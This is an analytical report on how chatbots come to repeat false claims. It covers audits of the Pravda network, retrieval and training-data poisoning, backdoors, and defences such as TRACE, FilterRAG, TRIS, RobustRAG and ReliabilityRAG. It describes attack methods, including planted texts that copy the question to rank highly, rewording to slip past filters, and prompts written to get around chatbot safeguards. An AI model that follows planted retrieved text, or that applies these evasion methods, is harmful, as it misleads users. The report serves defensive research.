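TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each document, leaving out punctuation, very common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring tokens into phrases. It keeps phrases that recur in several documents, usually four out of five. It then repeats the calculation with each phrase as y and raises an alarm if the same influential tokens again recur across documents. The idea is that an attacker's texts all push the model towards one answer, so the words of that answer should stand out in all of them.

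Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on six small open models, using the questions and planted texts from PoisonedRAG. With balanced settings, it detected about 88% of attacks across three of the models and wrongly flagged 13% of clean questions. With more sensitive settings, it also found the attacker's chosen answer in about 90% of cases on two datasets and over 70% on a third, HotpotQA.

But genuine documents also agree with each other. On 17 questions that Chen and colleagues selected because at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. TRACE can't determine whether the answer the documents share is true. It also isn't designed to catch a single planted document, because there is no second one to agree with it, and newer attacks often need only one. If one question in a thousand were under attack, the balanced settings would produce about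 150 alarms for every real detection. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE as a first screen before closer checks.

TRACE also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT. It measures only the influence of the retrieved text, so it could still point to a page even if the model would have given the same false answer from its weights.

### NewsGuard's 33%

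The Pravda dispute began in earnest with an audit by NewsGuard, whose staff took 15 false claims that the network had spread and wrote three questions about each. They asked neutrally whether the claim was true (the "innocent" question), asked a question that assumed it was ("leading"), and tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation ("malign"), in some cases with instructions for getting around its safeguards. NewsGuard put all 45 questions to ten chatbots, which repeated the false claim in 33.55% of responses, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no useful answer in 18.22%.

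NewsGuard's audit contains no test that could separate training from retrieval, but its evidence about routes, which consists of links and very recent articles, points to search. Many people still read the audit as a finding about training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the Russian network's articles had entered the chatbots' training data, and the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* made the same claim. NewsGuard's own report added to the confusion, because it opens by describing an infiltration of "retrieved data" but later explains the tactic as saturating training data with false text.

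Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, who published a rival study in October 2025, raise other objections to NewsGuard's 33% figure. They say NewsGuard didn't release its full set of questions, used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and didn't distinguish claims the chatbots repeated from claims they flagged as disinformation.

The complaint about prompts is partly fair. A third of the questions were malign, meaning they were written to draw out false claims. They accounted for 150 responses, and 151 responses in total were false. NewsGuard's examples show that some false answers came from other types of question, since six chatbots accepted the leading question about Truth Social and four repeated the effigy story when asked neutrally. But without separate figures for each type, malign questions could still account for most of the false answers, so the 33% can't be taken as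 the rate an ordinary user would see.

The complaint about coding is overstated. Under NewsGuard's rules, an answer that identified a claim as misinformation counted as a debunk, but one that repeated the claim with a warning to be cautious counted as misinformation. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*, NewsGuard found in 2024 that 152 of 570 responses repeated a false Russian narrative outright and 29 more did so with a disclaimer. Counting both gives the headline figure of 31.75%, while counting only the outright repetitions gives 26.7%. If the difference was similar in 2025, counting only outright repetitions would have lowered the 33% figure without changing the overall conclusion.

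Alongside the audit, NewsGuard announced a service to protect language models from foreign influence operations, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

In NewsGuard's May 2025 test, chatbots failed to counter Pravda's claims 24% of the time, counting refusals as failures (*May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots*, 2025). The March figure on the same measure was 52%. The May questions may have been easier, or the companies may have changed their chatbots. NewsGuard's debunking of the March claims had also been online for two months, where a chatbot could find it.

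That last possibility makes later repetitions hard to interpret. In November 2025 Alena Radina, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, tested ChatGPT and Copilot on two of NewsGuard's claims. Both chatbots rejected the claims and linked to fact-checkers (UTS (2025)). Radina calls her test anecdotal. It shows that the chatbots handled these claims well by then, but it is little evidence of how they handled them in March, before the fact-checks had spread.

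### Did chatbots get worse?

NewsGuard also regularly tests chatbots on false claims about a wide range of news topics. In the year to August 2025, false answers rose from 18% to 35% of responses, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. The remaining responses were debunks, so their share must have risen from 51% to 65%.

If we leave out refusals, the false share rose from 18 out of 69, or 26%, to 35%, which is a real deterioration but much less than a doubling. NewsGuard (2025) announced in its press release that the average fail rate had doubled, though its broader fail rate, which includes refusals, had dropped from 49% to 35%. It's reasonable to care most about false answers, since a refusal misleads nobody. But the doubling mostly reflects how often chatbots answered, and is weaker evidence of how well they evaluate what they read.

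NewsGuard blames real-time web search for the increase. Treating 2024 as the "off" condition in a large search-off test doesn't isolate the effect of search, because over the same period the companies both gave their chatbots web access and made them answer more questions, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out. Web search also doesn't easily explain Perplexity's results. Perplexity was built around web search from the start, yet The Decoder reports that it debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later.

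The choice of months matters too. The false rate was 28% in June 2025, 20% in July (NewsGuard, *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025) and 35% in August. Each round tests a different set of claims, typically ten, so a single claim that every chatbot repeats adds ten points. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the January 2026 rate at just over 28%. NewsGuard ran another round in May 2026, but its public announcement gives no overall rate. These figures are consistent with a lasting problem but too noisy to show whether it is growing.

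### Grooming or data voids?

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested whether the Pravda network had groomed chatbots. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, and asked for a list of sources with each answer. Each chatbot received every question eight times, four from Manchester and four from Bern, which gave 416 responses.

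Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit. Another three were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five closely followed stories that appeared only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 bioweapons laboratories in Armenia.

Only 21 responses, or 5%, supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34, or 8%, and only four of those used the link to support the falsehood. Of the other 30, ten still presented the claim as a matter of conflicting reports, and only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

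The 5% figure doesn't contradict NewsGuard's 33%, because Alyukov and colleagues asked no leading or malign questions and tested fewer chatbots seven weeks later. The 5% is probably closer to what users would get if they asked plainly whether a rumour is true.

Alyukov and colleagues also argue that the results reflect data voids rather than grooming. All 34 Pravda links appeared in response to NewsGuard's questions or the very specific ones, where reliable pages are scarce, and none appeared for the three well-known claims. If grooming had worked, they reason, the links should have appeared for all kinds of questions.

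This is weak evidence even for the pattern itself. The 34 links came from only five questions, and for three of these Copilot cited a Pravda site in all eight runs. Repeated runs of one question aren't independent, so the number of questions matters more than the number of responses. If how well known a claim was had no effect on which five of the 13 questions produced links, all five would still fall among the ten narrower ones about 20% of the time (252/1,287).

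The pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found may well be real, but it can't show whether false claims came from the weights or from retrieved text, because either source should produce it. A falsehood learned in training should also surface mainly on niche questions, where few true statements in the training data compete with it. All four chatbots decided for themselves when to search the web, and the researchers never switched search off. The links show only what the chatbots fetched.

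An even bigger gap in the argument is that 17 of the 21 false answers had no Pravda link. Gemini, which never linked to a Pravda site, gave 14 of them, and ChatGPT gave three. The percentages for each chatbot imply that Copilot and Grok-2 gave two each, and these must be the four answers that used Pravda links as support. A data void is a good explanation for those four. The other 17 could have come from other websites or from the weights, or the chatbots could have made them up. Alyukov and colleagues think the chatbots are unlikely to have made them up, because several supported the same false claims and none made up web addresses. But when a question names the claim, different models can give the same "yes" without any source.

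Deliberately filling a data void is also a form of manipulation, so the grooming and data-void explanations partly overlap. The void explains why a page ranks high, while the page itself may exist because of grooming, if grooming occurred. Alyukov and colleagues describe NewsGuard's concept of grooming as covering both training data and search indexes, but their own test treats it as an attack on training data. Under the broader definition, a Pravda page that a chatbot finds in a data void could count as successful grooming.

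They reply that Pravda sites republish pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, while a campaign aimed at data voids would presumably concentrate on obscure topics. This is a reasonable argument about intent, but not a strong one. Nobody can predict which obscure questions people will ask, and a network that automatically publishes millions of articles a year will fill many data voids without targeting them.

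The network's small readership also has more than one possible explanation. NewsGuard reports that one of the network's English sites had about 955 visitors a month, and takes this as a sign that the real audience is machines. It could also mean that the operation is failing and its managers are paid by volume. Alyukov and colleagues warn that Kremlin campaigns tend to exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, has claimed that his websites "infected" about 35% of the world's artificial intelligence, as UTS notes, but there is no good reason to believe him.

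Contracts and payments are better evidence of intent than publishing patterns. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank's website, which published about a hundred reports in nine days. According to a researcher at the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm created the site and received almost a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. *The Guardian* reported it as an effort to make chatbots argue for Israel. But the payments don't show whether any chatbot changed its answers.

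### Far fewer links to Pravda

The ISD study by Maristany de las Casas, also from October 2025, tested chatbots on broad subjects instead of particular false claims: NATO, peace talks, military recruitment, refugees and war crimes. Each subject had a neutral, a biased and a "malicious" question. The malicious questions were demands for sources to support a fixed opinion, such as details on how Ukraine and NATO were dragging out the war for profit. ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek answered in five languages, which gave 300 responses.

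About 18% of the responses cited a source that ISD attributes to the Russian state, such as RT, Sputnik or a site linked to Russian intelligence. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. Only two links in the study led to the Pravda network.

| Study | What it asked about | Responses | False answers | Links to Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 claims spread by Pravda | 450 | 33.55% | In 56 responses |
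| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 claims, mostly obscure | 416 | 5% | In 34 responses |
| Maristany de las Casas | Five broad topics | 300 | Not measured | Two links in total |

The two links don't show that the Pravda network had faded. ISD didn't test Copilot, which produced 28 of the 34 responses with Pravda links in the study by Alyukov and colleagues. ChatGPT and Gemini produced none there either. Broad questions also give a chatbot plenty of other pages to cite, including RT's. A chatbot can also cite a Russian source without giving a false answer. For example, a link to a Russian ministry may be useful to someone who asks for Russia's arguments, if the chatbot makes clear what the source is.

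Maristany de las Casas concludes that outsiders have too little data to judge whether grooming happens on a large scale. That seems right for training, but for search, the links and dates show that chatbots fetched Pravda articles in early 2025 and sometimes presented their claims as true. Newer models may also have learned from the network, since its pages have been in Common Crawl in large numbers since 2025, but none of these audits provides evidence of this.

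### Answers with more than one source

Some false answers don't fit either route neatly. Many assistants can save notes about a user and add them to the model's input in later conversations. Suppose someone asks for an airline's phone number, and the assistant fetches a scammer's number and saves it. Months later the user asks again, and the assistant gives the number from its notes without searching.

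An assistant may have retrieved a false number long before the question and saved it in a note. The number would then still appear with search switched off, so a tester could wrongly blame the weights. Asking from a new account would expose the mistake, because that account would have no such note. ISD's researchers used new accounts for every chatbot to keep their search history from affecting the results, which also excluded saved notes.

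A chatbot's own mistake can also become a source. Talbot and Olson report that during the war between Israel and Iran, the accounts that Perplexity and Grok run on X told users who asked that the story of the Chinese cargo plane was true. Grok cites posts on X in its answers, so it could later retrieve a chatbot's mistaken post as evidence. If a crawler collects the post, or an article that quotes it, the mistake could also enter a later model's training data.

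Columbia Journalism Review columnist Anika Collier Navaroli writes that whatever a chatbot takes in eventually becomes training data, where citations and sources vanish. The first claim is too broad, because filters remove most crawled pages and a fetched page doesn't automatically go into training. But she is right about the sources. Once the mistake is in the weights, the search-off test would correctly trace it to them but wouldn't show that a chatbot had started it. An investigator would have to look for the earliest dated copy of the claim, and if the mistake began in a private chat, there may be no public copy of that first answer.

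## Blocking and removing false content

If a developer traces a false answer to a fetched page, they can usually stop it quickly by keeping the page out of the search results. If the answer came from the weights, the developer has to change the model or wait for its successor. A developer has months to clean a training set before training, but a chatbot that searches the web has seconds to check the pages it fetches before it answers.

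### Cleaning the training data

The usual filters on web crawls don't check facts, so a developer who wants to exclude false content has to pick sites or subjects to drop, as the makers of TildeOpen did. This also removes accurate pages on the same subjects.

Deduplication removes repeated copies of a planted article, but it can also help the attacker. Suppose 500 sites reprint an accurate news report word for word, while an attacker publishes a false version in 50 different wordings. The false claim's share, n_F / (n_F + n_T), starts at 50 of 550 statements, or 9%. Deduplication reduces the accurate report to one copy but keeps all 50 false versions, which raises the false share to 50 of 51, or 98%. The example is extreme, since true facts normally appear in many wordings too, but an attacker can easily produce rewrites with a language model.

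Source records list where and when the crawler found each document, ideally with a hash of the text. They don't block anything at first, but if a website later turns out to belong to a propaganda network, the developer can use them to find all its pages in the training set and leave them out next time. The records are less useful once other sites have copied the text. In CulturaX, for example, most of the documents that matched Chinese state-coordinated media came from sites with no obvious link to the government.

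### Correcting a model after training

The simplest repair is more training on accurate text. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments on capital cities, this restored the model's correct answers to direct questions, but in one set-up its answers to related questions remained nearly useless.

A more targeted method is to edit a single fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated one layer of the model as a lookup table. The layer multiplies a list of numbers k, which represents a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, by a matrix of weights W, and the result carries information about that subject. The editor works out a result v that would make the model give the desired answer, then makes a small change to the matrix so that

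W′k = v

while the results for other subjects change as little as possible. An edit like this is far cheaper than retraining. But the developer has to know which fact is wrong, and the edit may not reach the facts that depend on it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* and found that editing methods often failed to update related facts consistently. Simply putting the new fact in the model's input worked better.

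Unlearning starts from the documents instead of the fact. The developer trains the model to give lower probability to the poisoned text while keeping its performance on other text, typically by minimising

(loss on text to keep) − λ × (loss on text to forget)

where λ sets how strongly to push against the unwanted text. This makes the false sentence less likely but doesn't teach the true one. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) applied several practical unlearning methods to poisoned image classifiers and language models. The methods did not remove the effects of the poison, even with a fairly large computing budget.

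Unlearned facts can also come back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. This recovered 88% of the original accuracy on other forgotten facts, which the retraining text did not reveal, so the methods had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it. The tests are two years old, and newer methods may do better, but a developer who relies on unlearning should check whether the false claim returns after further training.

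### Is a full retrain the only cure?

Developers can remove the effects of learned poison from a model's answers without a full retrain, although people often say they can't. Later training removed one of the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues planted during the main training run, and clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. Corrections and edits can also change the answer to a particular question.

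The claim is more plausible if "remove" means leaving the model as it would be if it had never seen the poisoned text. Editing and unlearning don't reliably achieve that, and neither did the corrections about capitals.

A developer can sometimes get a clean model without retraining from scratch, by returning to a copy saved before the poison arrived and repeating the training from there. This works well if the false documents came in during fine-tuning or in a late batch of data, but hardly helps if they were spread through the whole run. With 250 documents at random positions, the first one comes on average after 1/251 of the training, so returning to a copy saved just before it avoids repeating only about 0.4% of the work.

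Retraining from scratch won't necessarily remove the false content either, because a model trained on the same crawl will learn the same things. The developer has to find the poisoned documents first, though perhaps not all of them. If they found 200 of 250 backdoor documents, the remaining 50 would be fewer than the 100 that failed to implant a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. But 50 copies of a false claim might still be enough if no other document contradicts it.

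Training without the poisoned documents seems to be the only reliable way to remove their influence, though simpler fixes also seem to help. If a chatbot gives the wrong capital, editing the model or putting a corrected page in its input may be all the user needs. A hidden backdoor is a stronger reason to retrain, because the developer may not know the trigger and so can't test whether a simpler fix has worked.

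### Removing a site from search

Delisting a domain works quickly because it doesn't require changing the model. The search engine or the company that runs the chatbot adds the domain to a blocklist, and later searches no longer return its pages. Google's spam policy allows this for sites that try to manipulate its AI answers.

The operator can then move the same articles to a new domain. If a new domain appears every ten days and the search company takes three days to find and block each one, the articles are still available 30% of the time. Faster detection reduces that share, but the company has to keep blocking new domains. Each move requires the operator to pay for a domain registration and the search company to identify the site again without blocking an innocent one.

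A search company can't use delisting to remove a false comment on Reddit or a fake phone number on a university's website unless it is willing to drop the whole site from its results. Removing individual pages is more precise but slower. Neither method removes copies on other sites, such as an Azerbaijani website's repost of the RT article.

### Filtering fetched pages

The survey by Xu and colleagues covers 56 papers on defences, and only four of the defences mainly protect or repair the document collection. Most act on documents that the retriever has already found, or on the answer. They usually check for something odd about a planted text, so how well they work depends heavily on whether an attacker can write a text without that oddity.

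FilterRAG measures repetition. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reasoned that a planted text repeats the words of the question, in order to rank high, and the words of the false answer, in order to persuade. A small language model first answers the question from each text alone. The filter then calculates

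density = (occurrences of words that match the question or that answer) / (number of different words in the text)

and drops any text that scores 0.2 or more. A short planted passage with 25 different words and eight matching occurrences would score 0.32, so the filter would drop it. An honest passage with 80 different words and the same eight occurrences would score 0.1 and stay.

On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, FilterRAG reduced the attack's success rate from 86% to 3%. The model answered 77% of questions correctly, compared with 83% when the collection held no planted texts, mainly because the filter also discarded some genuine texts. A version that trains a classifier on several such measures reached 80% accuracy. Both accuracy and protection depend on the cutoff. On MS-MARCO with GPT-4, a stricter cutoff of 0.1 reduced accuracy from 84% to 62%, and a looser one of 0.5 let the attack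 succeed on 54% of questions.

The test was easy. Edemacu and colleagues arranged for each question to retrieve two planted and two honest texts. The model would read two texts, so a perfect filter always left enough honest ones. They didn't test an attacker who knows about the filter and could write longer passages with less repetition.

TRIS combines three checks. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, retrieve 50 documents and process them as follows:

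1. A second model, different from the retriever, sorts the documents into three groups by similarity, and the system keeps the largest group.
2. A filter drops documents whose first 20 tokens nearly repeat the question.
3. A language model answers the question from memory and drops documents that clearly contradict its answer, unless they give evidence that the fact has changed.

By default, the third check runs only when the first two disagree. With these settings, TRIS cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG's black-box attack from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Under attack, the system with TRIS answered 74%, 58% and 76% of questions correctly, in the same order, compared with 76%, 74% and 82% for an undefended system with no attack. Accuracy fell sharply on HotpotQA because TRIS discarded genuine documents that the model needed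 to combine.

The second check provided most of the protection, reducing the attack's success rate on Natural Questions to 4% by itself. It works because PoisonedRAG puts the question at the start of each planted text. When Bin Munir and colleagues paraphrased the question instead, nearly all the planted texts still reached the top 50, and the second check caught almost none of them. Running the third check on every document helped a lot against these paraphrased attacks, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The second check would probably also miss attacks such as AuthChain, which don't rely on copying the question.

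Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, also found that their own defence could fail. It screens documents as they enter the collection, ranks retrieved ones by trust, and compares the answers of three models from different companies. An attacker who left out the copied question and added a plausible title got all 500 test documents past the first screen. The defended system then did slightly worse than one with no defence.

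The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions, without and with each defence.

| Defence | Ordinary attack | Attacker who adapts to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| FilterRAG, with GPT-4o | 86% → 3% | Not tested |
| TRIS, first two checks | 67% → 3% | 45% → 32% |
| TRIS, all three checks on every question | 67% → 9% | 45% → 15% |
| TriShieldRAG | 79% → 1% | 56% → 62% |

The middle column shows little about how well these defences would work once attackers had read about them. Even the right-hand column may overstate how well they work, because the attackers there made only simple changes. Bin Munir and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew which model does the sorting or what the cutoffs are.

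Some filters do better. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), a paper on a defence called RAGDefender, reports that attackers who swapped in synonyms to make their planted passages less similar to each other had a success rate of 12%. But according to *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), no defence at the retrieval stage can stop a planted document that the retriever would rank highly anyway, and the model that writes the answer has to deal with it.

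### One answer from each page

When a model reads ten pages together, one of them can affect how it interprets the other nine. CorruptRAG exploits this with planted text that describes the correct answer as outdated. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this influence between pages by giving the model one page at a time and then combining the separate answers, so a planted page can corrupt only the answer generated from it.

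For multiple-choice questions, the system takes the answer with the most votes. Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear in enough answers. The model then writes its final answer from these keywords without seeing the pages again. Another version combines the model's probabilities for each next token across the pages.

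With one planted page among ten, RobustRAG reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG-style attacks on Natural Questions from 37% to 12% or 7% with a Mistral model, depending on the version. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, the rate fell from 80% to 15% or 11%. Without an attack, the method lowered accuracy on short questions by at most 7 points. The drop was larger for longer answers. Mistral's score for short biographies fell from 78 to 65 out of 100 with keywords and to 71 with the better of the other settings. Answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long.

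Xiang and colleagues also proved a minimum accuracy for the method against any attacker, even one who knows every detail of it. In a vote, each planted page can add at most one vote, so the right answer is safe if its lead among the honest pages is larger than the number of planted pages. With one planted page in ten, the keyword version with Mistral was guaranteed to answer at least 38% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly under any attack, and it answered 72% correctly in the attacks tested.

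Several later methods also keep pages separate. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) describes a vote that groups answers by meaning, which cut the success rate of its own attack from 57.5% to 38.2% with five pages and 31.4% with ten. Adding defences in the retriever reduced the rate to 21.3% but took 11 times as long. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) proposes a method that needs less computation: the model receives all the documents at once but can't use one document to interpret another.

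Keeping the pages apart causes problems when the answer depends on several of them, as it usually does in HotpotQA. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested an adapted version of RobustRAG's keyword method on that dataset. With one planted text among five, the method stopped the attacker's answer on 15 of 100 questions and introduced it on 15 others. A success rate that counts only prevented attacks would omit the second group.

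Dahal and Xiong counted an answer as false if it contained the attacker's chosen words, a method that can also be misleading. TrustRAG, another defence, seemed to prevent 20 false answers and introduce 20 new ones. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers and found that 16 of the preventions were real, but only six of the introductions. In the other 14 apparent introductions, the model had mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it. When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim, TrustRAG cut endorsements from 35 to 11 per 100 questions.

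They also tried just telling the model to be careful about unreliable evidence, but endorsements of the false answer rose from 35 to 61 per 100 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. Warnings had reduced harmful actions in experiments by Kanaan and colleagues. Because these results differ, a developer can't assume that a cautious instruction will help without testing it.

### When planted pages win the vote

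Suppose a system fetches ten pages, three of them planted, takes a separate answer from each, and picks the most common one. If the other seven pages all give the right answer, that answer wins by seven votes to three. If the system finds only three pages and two are planted, the false answer wins by two votes to one, even if the model reads every page perfectly.

Small votes are even weaker when some honest pages don't contain the answer. Suppose each honest page has an 80% chance of giving the right answer and otherwise gives none. If three of ten pages are planted, the right answer still wins 97% of the time. If one of three is planted, which is about the same share, the right answer wins outright only when both honest pages contain it, which happens 64% of the time.

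*SMSR* (2026), a study of poisoned memory in AI agents, describes how a minority of identical false answers can win a vote when a program counts exact wording and the other answers are all phrased differently. Grouping answers by meaning solves this problem, but the grouping then has to be reliable.

Voting therefore protects least in a data void, where there are few honest pages to outvote the planted ones. Fetching more pages doesn't help if the extra ones are about something else. RobustRAG discards pages that produce "I don't know", then keeps a keyword only if it appears in at least a fifth of the remaining answers or in three of them, whichever is fewer. If all ten pages produce an answer, a keyword found only in the answer from one planted page is rejected, but if the other nine pages are irrelevant, the keyword is accepted because the planted page's answer is the only one left. A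 stricter system could refuse to answer unless several independent pages agreed, but it would also withhold many true answers that appear on only one page.

Using several models doesn't solve this. In tests by Mohanty and colleagues, three models read the same pages, and the planted pages led them to agree. Their agreement reached 0.96 out of 1 while the attack succeeded almost 99% of the time. TriShieldRAG worked only while the planted share of retrieved pages stayed below 21%, 25% or 56%, depending on the collection. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 13% of the time when one of five pages was planted and 42% when two were.

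Detectors can fail for a similar reason. Dahal and Xiong tested one that looked for unusual retrieval scores. It caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when one of five pages was planted, but none when all five were, presumably because no page stood out from the rest.

A few defences still work when most of the retrieved texts are planted. RAGDefender kept the attack's success rate at 18%, against 99% without a defence, when planted passages outnumbered genuine ones ten to one. With TrustRAG, the model endorsed the false answer on only about 3% of Natural Questions and 10% of HotpotQA questions when all five retrieved texts were planted. TrustRAG looks for suspicious groups of similar texts and uses the model's own knowledge, which probably helps with trivia the model learned in training but not with a newly invented subject. Honest sites that reprint one news agency's report also look very similar,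 so a filter that targets similar texts may remove accurate ones.

### Favouring pages that rank higher

A vote can favor some pages over others. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also takes a separate answer from each page, then uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other, and breaks ties in favor of the set with higher-ranked pages. The chatbot then reads this set together, so it loses less detail than when it works from keywords.

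The table shows the share of Natural Questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly from ten pages. The attack was a prompt injection in one page. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false claims.

| Method | No attack | Attack on the top page | Attack on the tenth page |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

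ReliabilityRAG does better than RobustRAG in all three columns and has almost no downside when there is no attack. However, its mathematical guarantee holds only if at most a fifth of the pages are planted and the contradiction checker rarely errs. With a perfect checker, it would hold as long as fewer than half the pages were planted.

Shen and colleagues favour higher-ranked pages because search engines have fought manipulation for more than two decades, which should make it harder for an attacker to reach the top. Xiang and colleagues chose not to use rank because an attacker can manipulate it too. Each position makes sense for different queries. Rank is a useful signal on a popular subject, but in a data void, a system that relies on it may give the most weight to an untrustworthy page.

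A version of ReliabilityRAG for larger sets of pages illustrates the risk. It draws random samples from 50 pages, and each page is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it, so the top page is about 175 times as likely to be drawn as the last. When the attack was on the top page, Mistral's biographies scored 57.5 with this defence and 67.9 without it. On short questions, the defence helped even when the attack was on the top page.

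Ranking sources by the publisher's reputation instead of by search position would make it harder for a new domain to outrank established ones. It would also penalize a small local site that happens to be the only accurate source, and it wouldn't stop false posts on a reputable platform.

### When a correction arrives

A correction published on the web can appear in a chatbot's search-based answers as soon as a search engine has indexed it and ranks it high enough for the chatbot's queries, which may take hours or days. The chatbot also has to treat the correction as accurate after finding it, and two Gemini models in Full Fact's test did not.

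The same correction reaches the weights only through a later training run. Suppose someone publishes it on 1 March, when the current model's training data ends in January and the next model, with data up to June, is due in December. A chatbot that searches could give the right answer in the first week of March, while one that answers from its weights might repeat the falsehood for another nine months. The next model will also miss the correction if the crawl doesn't collect it or the filters remove it, and people who keep using the older model won't benefit. Once fact-checks are in the training data, they may help the model reject the claim without a search.

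Taking down the false page has a similar delay. Search engines drop it after they next visit the address, but Common Crawl keeps its earlier releases, so a developer who trains on one of them next year will still get the page. Likewise, if a publisher replaces a false article with a correction at the same address, chatbots can fetch the correction, but the old version remains available for training.
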